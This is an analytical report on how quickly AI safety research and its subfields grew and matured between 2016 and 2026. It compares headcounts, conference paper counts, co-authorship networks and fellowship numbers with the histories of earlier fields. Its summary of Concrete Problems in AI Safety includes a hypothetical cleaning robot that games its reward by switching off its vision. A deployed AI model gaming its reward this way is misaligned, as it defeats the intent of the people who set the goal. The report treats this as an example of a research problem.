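# How quickly AI safety subfields have matured, 2016 to 2026

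## What it means for a research field to mature

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. In 2016 a few dozen people worked on it. By 2026 the field had its own methods, courses and workshops, and several subfields had their own histories.

Research fields usually take a long time to become established. Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied the histories of ten fields, each aimed at building a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. They judged when each became "self-sustaining", meaning able to attract money and expertise without relying on one small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten had done so. The median time from the first deliberate work was 18 years; genetic circuits took 5 and cultured meat took 63. The fields were hand-picked and the dates rest partly on the researchers' judgement,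 so 18 years is a rough guide at best. At that pace, a field that began in 2016 would become self-sustaining in 2034.

A slow start does little harm in most sciences, but AI safety research needs to mature before transformative AI (AI whose effects on society would rival those of the industrial revolution) arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. If it arrives within years, a field that needs decades to mature will be too late to help. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI capabilities, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whether the research can keep pace depends on how fast the field is developing, which is hard to measure.

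### What counts as AI safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety covers advanced systems and misaligned behaviour, which departs from what people intended. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses an especially narrow definition, in which the field deals with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence. The broad sense adds fairness, privacy and general reliability.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad sense, in which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. They also document how often AI safety researchers talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar view after reading 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common concern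 was noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers dealt with existential risk. But as they acknowledge, their search largely left out preprints and online forums, where much of the narrow work first appears, so their result describes the peer-reviewed literature better than the field as a whole.

The measured growth rate depends on the definition. A broad count starts from a larger base, so the same hundred newcomers produce a smaller percentage increase. Comparing a narrow count for 2016 with a broad one for 2026 would be worse, because some of the apparent growth would come from the change of definition.

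Four subfields matter most for what follows. One is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a neural network's internal numbers to work out how it computes its outputs. Older methods might show which part of an input most affected the output, while mechanistic researchers look for the causal steps between the two. They hope that understanding these steps will let them predict behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

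Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. It has trouble with such work because it needs people who can tell good outputs from bad. In debate, one of the best-known proposals for scalable oversight, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, and a person who could not have checked the answer directly picks the winner.

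Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, seriously harmful things, such as making a dangerous chemical. Some evaluators use standard sets of questions, and others write new tasks for each evaluation. A bad result shows what a model can do, but not what it will do once a company releases it.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers test it by specifying what an imagined attacker wants, knows and can do, and then attacking the model as that attacker would.

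### Starting the clock in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) is a convenient starting point. It set out five problems that its authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought ready for experiment. The paper was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems and illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

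A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). It should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping techniques (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

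Work on AI safety and related problems began well before 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied very advanced AI for years, with little attention to the machine learning systems of the day. Engineers had formally verified the US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, though such proofs were often not feasible for machine learning. A 2015 open letter calling for research on beneficial AI drew about 8,600 signatures. Fairness, privacy and security each had a research literature. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion of AI safety risks as "very hypothetical and speculative". That was fair to the debate about superintelligence but less so to security researchers, who had been studying attacks on machine learning since at least 2010.

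Of the four subfields, only scalable oversight is among the five problems, and even its name was not yet settled. The abstract uses "scalable supervision" and the body uses "scalable oversight". Precursors of the other three appear near the end of the paper, in a list of related topics, under security, transparency and abuse. The subfields were therefore of different ages in 2016, and no single starting date is equally fair to all of them. The choice of starting date also matters for the field as a whole. The Future of Humanity Institute published a technical report on controlling AI motivation in 2010, and an 18-year period counted from that report would end in 2028.

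### Four measures and how they mislead

Maturity, for a subfield, can mean progress on four measures: headcount, publications, shared methods and uptake.

Headcount is the number of people working in a field, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time count as one. It measures how much effort a problem is getting but not whether that effort produces anything, since a newcomer counts the same as someone with ten years of results. Price (1965), a historian who pioneered the measurement of science, estimated from citations between papers that the typical cluster of authors at a research front has about 100 members, give or take a factor of two. A subfield much smaller than that is probably one circle of acquaintances. One several times larger has probably split into several circles, and headcount doesn't show whether they read each other's work.

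Publication counts measure a field's output, but there is no agreement on which publications belong to AI safety. ETO, a project that tracks AI research, had to write its own definition of AI safety and train a classifier to apply it, and it warns that the resulting numbers are estimates. Its rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count as AI safety research.

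The rest of AI has also grown, so safety's share of papers is a better guide than its paper count to whether it is growing faster than the field as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that paper counts rose in all five subfields it covered, and rose faster after 2015. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the number of AI safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while their share of accepted papers rose 13-fold.

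More papers may not mean more knowledge, either. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish about 1,000 papers a year, 49% of new papers were disruptive, roughly meaning that later authors cited them instead of the work they built on. In fields that publish 100,000 a year, 13% were. The list of most-cited papers also stopped changing as fields grew. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on work they already know, though they cannot rule out other causes. AI safety is still at the small end of this range, so this problem applies less to it than to machine learning as a whole, where safety researchers compete with others for many of the same readers.

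Shared methods are the tools, benchmarks and standards of evidence that make results from separate groups comparable. This measure comes closest to the everyday idea of a mature science, because without common methods one group cannot check or build on another's findings. But a whole field can share a bad tool. Amodei and colleagues discuss a possible example called empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It is precise, and any laboratory could compute it, but it assigns a single bit to an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. If every group had used empowerment to measure an agent's impact, their results would have been comparable but would have badly understated the impact of agents like this one.

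Uptake is the use of research results by AI developers in training, testing or deploying their models. Of the four measures, it is the closest to actual safety, because a method protects people only if developers use it. Its weakness is that companies also adopt techniques for reasons unrelated to safety. A technique that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use will spread whether or not it makes the chatbot safer, and a sound but expensive precaution may not spread at all. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, therefore argues for safety techniques so good that adopting them becomes a competitive advantage. That may well be the best strategy, but it also makes uptake harder to interpret as evidence of the research's quality.

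These measures leave out money. Bridgespan's *Field Building on Multiple Timescales*, written for philanthropists, includes resources and public-sector systems among six characteristics of a field, and Snodin's definition requires varied sources of funding. A subfield could do well on all four measures and still collapse if one donor stopped funding it.

### Growth rates and ceilings

Compound annual growth is the constant yearly percentage that would carry a quantity from its first value to its last:

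growth = (last ÷ first)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

A hypothetical subfield with 50 researchers that grows by 40% a year would have 70 people after one year, 98 after two and 192 after four. Its doubling time (ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth)) would be just over two years. Established science grows far more slowly. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) puts the long-run growth of publications in the life sciences at 5.07% a year, a doubling time of 14 years. But high percentage growth is easier for a small subfield, since this one would need only 20 recruits to grow by 40% in its first year.

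No field can keep this up. Price's book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) made the point about science as a whole, and a review in The New York Review of Books spelled out the absurdity: at the current rate, the country would have two scientists for every inhabitant within a century. The foreword to the later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, stresses that what deserves notice is the logistic character of the growth, more than the exponential rise. A logistic curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. If N₀ is the starting size, r the early growth rate and K the ceiling, the size after t years is

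N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

While N is far below K, this is almost the same as exponential growth. The table shows how the invented subfield grows under three assumptions: no ceiling, a ceiling of 20,000 people and a ceiling of 2,000. In each case r is ln 1.4, or about 0.34, which corresponds to 40% growth a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 20,000 | Ceiling of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
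| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 | 192 | 191 | 179 |
| 10 | 1,446 | 1,352 | 852 |
| 20 | 41,834 | 13,542 | 1,911 |

A headcount in year 4 would be 191 or 179, depending on the ceiling. Disagreement over who counts as an AI safety researcher could easily change the count by more than that difference of 12. Yet by year 20, one version of the subfield is seven times the size of the other.

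Better statistics help only so much. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* reports a test on simulated data for coral regrowing over a reef, where the true ceiling was known. When the data covered only the early and middle parts of the curve, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide, and the earliest observations may have carried no information about the ceiling.

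A slowdown also does not prove that the ceiling is near. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing. The fit gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. It was compatible both with an epidemic that flattened and with one that kept growing exponentially at a lower rate. Much of the uncertainty remained even with error-free artificial data. The same difficulty probably applies to research fields because researchers train and recruit other researchers, although they do not spread like a virus.

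### Three possible answers

AI safety may be maturing faster than earlier fields did. In that case, its subfields would have grown faster than those fields had at a similar age, and shared methods and uptake would also have come early. Alternatively, AI safety may be maturing at the usual pace, and its rapid growth from a tiny base would look unremarkable beside the early years of other sciences. The concern would then be that an ordinary pace could still be too slow.

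The remaining possibility is that the field is growing without maturing. The numbers of people and papers would rise, but research groups would keep using incompatible methods, or agree on methods that don't work, and developers would adopt little of their work. For the first few years, someone counting only people and papers couldn't distinguish this from a field maturing faster than earlier fields did. Telling the two apart requires measuring shared methods and uptake, for which good numbers are hardest to find. The answer may also differ between subfields.

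## How fast earlier scientific fields grew

Comparing AI safety with other young fields shows whether it has grown unusually fast. Most of the usable numbers are author counts, because publication databases go back decades and staff lists rarely do.

### An epidemic model of research

In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues counted authors in six fields and fitted a model from epidemiology to the counts. Two of the fields are in theoretical physics: cosmological inflation (a very rapid expansion of the early universe) and cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from that period). Two are biomedical: prions (the misfolded proteins behind "mad cow disease") and H5N1 influenza (bird flu). The other two are carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

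In the model, a research topic spreads from person to person like a disease. Everyone who might work on the topic belongs to one of four groups, which together contain N people.

| Group | Change per year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (S): might take up the topic | ΛN − βSI/N | New people arrive, and some start learning after contact with an active researcher |
| Exposed (E): learning it, not yet publishing | βSI/N − κE | Learners finish their training |
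| Active (I, for "infected"): publishing and able to teach others | κE − γI | Trained people start publishing, and others stop |
| Recovered (R): no longer publishing on it | γI | Former authors accumulate |

Λ is the recruitment rate, the rate at which new potential researchers appear. β is the contact rate, the number of people an active researcher would win over in a year if nearly everyone were still susceptible. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years and the average active period 1/γ years. Dividing β by γ gives the reproductive number, the number of people one researcher would win over during an active period under the same condition. For H5N1 that is 1.47 people a year for 1.7 years, or about 2.4. The full model also includes a term, ρ, that lets repeated contact with active researchers shorten an apprenticeship, but it made little difference outside prion research.

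| Field | Susceptible at start | Recruitment | Apprenticeship (years) | Active period (years) | Reproductive number | Productivity exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 7% a year | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 159 people a year | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions | 14,262 | 469 people a year | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 138 people a year | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
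| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 4% a year (disputed below) | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 103% a year from 1990 (disputed below) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |

The apprenticeships last 1.4 to 5 years, about as long as a PhD or a postdoctoral job. An increase in newcomers therefore shows up in the author counts a year or more later, sometimes five.

The other columns are less reliable. For each field, the fitting procedure could adjust nine numbers (four starting sizes and five rates) to match a single curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. For example, the seven-month career length for cosmic string theorists came from the fit rather than from career data. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that publication and PhD records could supply some of these quantities directly.

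Their recruitment figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 40–50% a year for both carbon nanotubes and quantum computing, but the table of fitted values lists 0.04 for nanotubes and 1.03 for quantum computing. The table is almost certainly right for nanotubes. A population of 31,000 growing at 4% a year from 1992 would have reached about 52,000 by 2005, whereas 45% growth would have produced more than 10 million potential nanotube researchers. Neither figure is believable for quantum computing. At 1.03 a year from 1990, the population would have passed 60 billion by 2005, and even 45% gives about 10 million. The figures in the text may come from the wrong row of the table, since the values of κ for these two fields are 0.50 and 0.41. That leaves a usable range of 4–7% a year, or 138 to 469 people a year where a fixed number fits better.

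The productivity exponent, α, does not depend on the epidemic model. It comes from comparing each year's new papers with that year's new authors:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant for each field. If α is 1, doubling the number of newcomers doubles the number of papers. The same doubling multiplies papers by 2.6 if α is 1.37, the value for quantum computing after its take-off, and by 1.7 if α is 0.78, the value for prions. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of new opportunities and a value below 1 as a sign that opportunities are running out. But they suspect that heavy funding and media attention raised the exponents for the two technological fields.

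### A slow start and a fast one

Cosmic strings and prions came close to the S-shaped curve, but the number of authors publishing on inflation rose in almost a straight line for more than twenty years. Quantum computing and carbon nanotubes differ most in how they began.

References to quantum computation go back to the late 1960s. In 1982 the physicist Richard Feynman showed how quantum systems could compute, and in 1985 David Deutsch proved that a quantum computer could in principle model any physical process. Few other researchers entered the field. In the mid-1990s Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms that would let a quantum computer do certain tasks much faster than an ordinary one, and experimenters produced the first working demonstrations. After more than twenty years of slow growth, the field began to grow almost exponentially.

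Bettencourt and colleagues reproduced the delay in their model by starting recruitment in 1990. They note that a series of longer apprenticeships, or a contact rate that changed over time, might have reproduced it equally well. The change in productivity is easier to see in the data, where the exponent was 1.00 until about 1994–95 and 1.37 afterwards. Quantum computing would have looked stagnant if judged on its first twenty years, although some of its most important theory was already in print.

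Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon. People had described them before 1991, but research began to grow quickly that year, when Sumio Iijima of the electronics company NEC found a new way to make them. Many scientists were already studying fullerenes, a related family of carbon molecules, and needed little retraining. The fitted model starts with 501 people in the exposed group, against six or fewer in every other field. With an average apprenticeship of two years, about 200 of the 501 would have begun publishing on nanotubes within the first year, even without any newcomers to the field.

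Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report for the US Department of Energy, counted 25,464 authors in the nanotube literature by 2005. They counted 7,518 in quantum computing, whose literature was 25 years older. Much of that gap probably reflects how many trained researchers were available in neighbouring fields, so it is weak evidence of how good either idea was. AI safety can draw on researchers trained in machine learning, which makes nanotubes a fairer comparison for its recent growth than quantum computing.

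### When separate groups become one field

A co-authorship network has a dot for every author in a field and a line between any two who have written a paper together. A young field usually appears as scattered clusters, one for each research group. As people collaborate across groups, the clusters merge until one contains most of the authors.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, treat this merger as the moment a field forms. They argue that widespread collaboration requires shared questions, concepts and techniques, which would make the merger an indirect sign of shared methods. To find when it happened in nine fields, they tracked the share of authors in the largest cluster and how much the other clusters varied in size. That variation peaks just as the large cluster emerges.

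The number of authors at the transition ranged from 18 in H5N1 influenza to 6,285 in sustainability science. It was 61 for prions, 114 for inflation, 157 for carbon nanotubes, 171 for quantum computing, 228 for cosmic strings, 915 for string theory and 1,460 for nanotechnology as a whole. Five of the nine figures fall between 61 and 228, close to Price's estimate of about 100 people at a typical research front. The highest are mostly for broad fields that draw on several disciplines. A single subfield such as mechanistic interpretability should therefore be compared with nanotubes or prions, and AI safety as a whole with nanotechnology.

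Around the transition, the networks looked like chains of tight groups joined by a few collaborations. In their 2008 report, Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested that postdoctoral researchers supply many of these links, since they change institutions every few years and keep their collaborators. They called this suggestion preliminary, but it would also explain why networks in theoretical physics grew denser faster than those in biomedicine, where postdoctoral jobs last about a third longer.

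Cold fusion was the only failed field that Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) studied in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*. Between 1980 and 2005, 1,637 people published 871 papers on it without forming a large cluster of collaborators. In the successful fields, the average number of collaborators per author rose by up to 30% each time the field doubled in size, but in cold fusion it did not rise. They concluded that "pathological" fields seemingly never make the transition to a large cluster, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Making the transition also doesn't prove that a field has succeeded. According to the 2008 report, the network of all US patents may go through a similar transition, and patents are not a field.

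A larger test gave the idea mixed support. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by their wording, without information about the authors. Most topics, including quantum computing, developed a dominant cluster. Research on the mechanical properties of materials never did, although it is not a pseudoscience. A topic may fail to merge only because it is a loose label for work in several fields.

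Mature fields also vary in how connected they are. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016), a study of physics education research, compiled earlier results from other fields. The largest cluster of researchers linked by coauthorship ranged from 57% of authors in computer science to 93% in biomedicine. In transportation research, the largest cluster's share rose from 3.4% in 1975 to 67.4% in 2025, according to *Beyond coauthorship* (2026). Peridynamics, a way of modelling how materials crack, began with one author in 2000. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (Dahal and Seleson, 2026) counted 3,195 authors by 2024. About half were in the largest cluster, and the next largest had 42 people.

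*What holds AI safety together* is one of two partial tests of the AI safety field. In it, a group of social science PhD students mapped 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found over 95% of the 1,815 authors in one cluster. That share is higher than in biomedicine, but a high share was likely because the students picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and following prominent researchers, who tend to have many collaborators. With about nine authors for every paper, a few big teams could also connect hundreds of people. Commenters on the post objected that 200 papers was too few, and one thought fellowship programs alone would bring the total to 400 or 500.

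*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a much wider sample of 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. Among safety researchers with at least two papers, 40% of pairs were within seven co-authorship steps of each other. If those pairs all belong to one cluster, it contains at least 63% of these researchers, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. That share is within the range for mature fields. But it leaves out the 78% of authors in the sample with only one paper, who are probably less connected.

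AI safety has therefore probably passed the transition, at least among its regular authors. Neither study found when this happened or how many authors the field had at the time, and a comparison with the nine earlier fields would require both.

### Fields that funders tried to build

Most of these fields grew out of a discovery or a public emergency. AI safety has also had funders who set out to enlarge it. One of them, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), commissioned a history of similar efforts, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017). Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016.

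Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors' organisations mostly declined to answer. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions. The Hastings Center opened in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million in early funding, through the end of the 1970s, probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

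Bioethics spread quickly into medical schools and hospitals. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in 4.3% of larger hospitals. Two years later, after a presidential commission had urged hospitals to set up such committees, 60% of hospitals had one, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital. Money alone was probably not enough. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists remained marginal.

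Other successes took longer or cost more. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatric medicine by 2012, after about 30 years of grants. Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and entered the mainstream of academic law in the 1980s. Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work.

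They did not work for cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, or for molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. Cryonics dates from the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of the study. Advocates of both fields sought public support before they had done much technical work, and disparaged the scientists best placed to help them. Those scientists then opposed them. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists barred cryonicists from their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

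In the early 2000s, the US government organised its support for nanotechnology around more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and largely passed over Drexler's. Nanotechnology in that broader sense had 333,990 authors by 2010, but the popularity of the name did little for Drexler's field, which had helped popularise it.

The simplest explanation is that both fields' central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser raises this possibility, and is unsure whether the quarrels had much effect. He investigated every case quickly except bioethics. His evidence supports the claim that funders can speed up a field, but doesn't reliably show by how much.

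### Missing failures and inflated counts

These samples contain few failures because researchers usually study fields that grew, and most new directions never produce enough papers to attract a historian. Fast early growth also doesn't show which fields will last. Ackermann (2006), in *Failed information epidemics*, describes how an exciting result can attract many scientists and produce a burst of papers, and how those scientists leave when nobody can confirm it. This happened with cold fusion and with polywater, a supposed new form of water.

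The author totals are also cumulative, so someone who wrote one paper in 1985 and then left the field is still counted in the 2005 total. The total for cosmic strings was 2,292. If the fitted values are right, the field took in 159 people a year and each stayed active for seven months, so only about 90 were active at any one time. The true number was probably higher, because the seven-month figure is doubtful, but a cumulative total can be many times larger than the number of people active in a field at one time.

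Author counts also depend on the search terms used. The 2008 report lists 25,464 nanotube authors by 2005, while the 2015 paper lists 4,190 by 2011. A cumulative total cannot fall, so the two searches must have covered different literatures. Between the same two sources, the count for H5N1 influenza rises from 1,281 authors in 2005 to 66,629 in 2011. Some of that may be real growth after the bird flu scares, but a 52-fold rise in six years looks more like the result of a broader search. The critical sizes for these two fields are therefore uncertain.

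### Ranges for comparison

The totals still give a rough estimate of growth. Assuming that each field started with one author, the fewest possible, gives an upper limit on its average growth rate. From the start of each literature to 2005, that limit was 24% a year for prions, 26% for quantum computing, 31% for cosmic strings, 39% for string theory, 40% for inflation and 41% for H5N1 influenza. Peridynamics did start with one author, and its total grew by 44% a year until 2019 and by 24% a year from 2019 to 2024.

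Carbon nanotube research grew by an average of 35% a year if the 501 people who were nearly ready to publish count as members from the beginning. If they don't, its growth reaches up to 118% a year, and the field seems far ahead of the others. Cold fusion grew by at most 34% a year. A young field whose total number of authors grows by 30 or 40% a year is therefore growing at an ordinary rate, and may still be a dead end.

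| Measure | Historical range | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in total authors | At most 24–41% a year; up to 118% for nanotubes | Cumulative totals, over 13 to 45 years |
| Apprenticeship | 1.4–5 years | Fitted, not observed |
| Productivity exponent | 0.78–1.37 | May partly reflect funding |
| Authors when the field linked up | 18–6,285; 61–228 in five of nine fields | Depends on the search terms |
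| Authors in the largest cluster | About 50% in peridynamics, 57–93% in mature fields | Depends on which papers are included |
| First major institute to teaching in most medical schools | About 15 years | Bioethics only |

The growth rates are the easiest figures to misuse because they are based on cumulative totals, which count everyone who has ever worked in a field. If a field kept a staff of 100 but replaced a quarter of them with newcomers each year, its cumulative total would rise by 25 a year even though the field wasn't growing. Comparing a count of AI safety's current staff with these historical totals would therefore tend to make AI safety's growth look slower than it is.

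## People and papers in AI safety since 2016

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every headcount is an estimate, and estimates for the same year have differed threefold. Papers are easier to count, and their number has grown much faster than the number of staff, partly because most of the new authors work outside the organisations the headcounts cover.

### Headcounts

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents were working on technical research to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and about 100 in non-technical areas such as governance. The estimate was based on staff pages, publications and information from employees. Other estimates from that year put technical research at 100 to 200 people.

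Earlier estimates were about 30 people for 2017, 50 for 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021. Going from 50 in 2020 to 300 in 2022 would mean growth of 145% a year, but different people made those two estimates from different lists. Benjamin Todd's figures of 30 for 2017 and 100 for 2022 imply growth of 27% a year.

A 2025 repeat of the 2022 count found about 600 technical FTEs at 67 organisations, twice the 2022 figure, which is growth of 26% a year. The non-technical figure rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, but it is much less reliable. One commenter on the 2022 list thought its non-technical total should be nearer 55, because several organisations had few or no full-time safety researchers. The 2025 list included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter worked on the governance of transformative AI.

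A curve fitted to the 2025 list puts growth in technical staff at only 21% a year since 2010, which is probably too low. Past staff numbers were not available, so the calculation used each organisation's 2025 number for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, had an estimated 30 safety researchers in 2025, so it is counted as having had 30 when it began in 2010. The ten entries that date from 2016 or earlier list 108 staff in total, including 20 at two institutes that closed in 2024. Someone who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research. If the true number in 2016 was between 30 and 50, growth since then has averaged 32–40% a year.

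In 2022, McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year. This is more realistic for most organisations, but it is still an assumption about their past sizes.

The change of assumption also helps explain why the estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 in the first version to over 100 in the second. The rest of the increase came from organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. One commenter noticed that the revisions always went upwards, and suggested that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. If both years were undercounted by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged. But if the second list was more complete than the first, some of the 26% growth reflects better searching.

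Much of the growth is real, though. Founding dates are easier to check than old staff numbers, and about 240 of the 600 people worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

Commenters also pointed out that the list covers people at organisations known for AI safety, rather than everyone working on AI safety. It leaves out many academics and most Chinese groups. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical FTEs there, while the list had 10. Other errors raised the count, including one organisation that appeared twice. On balance, the technical total is more likely to be too low than too high.

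Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Another year of growth at 26% would bring the technical total to about 750. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. That estimate covers more kinds of work than the technical count of 600, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate a year's growth.

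### Thousands of fellows

About 20 research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, at least three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. Most fellows are newcomers who spend a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. The autumn fellowship at MATS (2026), one of the best-known programs, lasts ten weeks. If every fellow worked full-time for ten weeks, the year's intake would amount to 385–480 full-time equivalents. Some programs last longer, but SPAR, the largest, is part-time and remote, according to Kairos, which runs it. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round.

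It is unclear how many fellows stay in the field. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs and found about 80% working in AI safety. The profiles covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who leave the field may be less likely to list a fellowship in it. The judgement of who still worked in AI safety was also quick and informal. About a fifth of the sample had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programs' totals counts some people more than once.

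The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the headcounts. If 80% of the 2026 fellows took jobs in the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year to a workforce of about 1,100 in 2025, including non-technical staff. Either the headcounts miss a large part of the field or most fellows do not move into full-time safety jobs, and both are probably true to some extent.

Many AI safety fellowships reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while organisations struggle to find senior researchers to supervise junior ones. In terms of the epidemic model, the field has plenty of susceptible people, and its growth depends more on how many of them each established researcher can train.

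### Papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept 20–30% of submissions. In 2026, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 by title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, defined narrowly as work on frontier systems and misalignment. Papers on reliability, fairness and general capabilities went into separate classes.

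| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew by 109% a year:

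(744 ÷ 9)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 1.09

The total number of accepted papers grew by 29% a year. Safety therefore grew much faster than machine learning as a whole, and this would still be true if the classification had large errors. Safety's exact growth rate is less certain because it is calculated from a starting count of nine papers. If the model had missed nine more in 2019, the rate would be 86%.

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, then doubled the next year. Their share has risen by roughly two percentage points a year since 2023, which is closer to linear than exponential growth.

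*Whose Safety?* covers these three conferences and seven others, and gives nearly the same growth rate, 107% a year from 2020 to 2025, against 24% for all papers. The two datasets share many papers and both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. But *Whose Safety?* checked its labels with a model from another family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding which to keep as possible safety or ethics research. They agreed less well about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed 30 disagreements from the initial screening and found 18 papers that the main model should have dropped, and none that it had wrongly dropped. The second stage of classification removes some of the wrongly kept papers.

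Both datasets omit preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They are therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the field's whole output. A paper can also be labelled as safety research without mattering for any serious risk.

### What the papers are about

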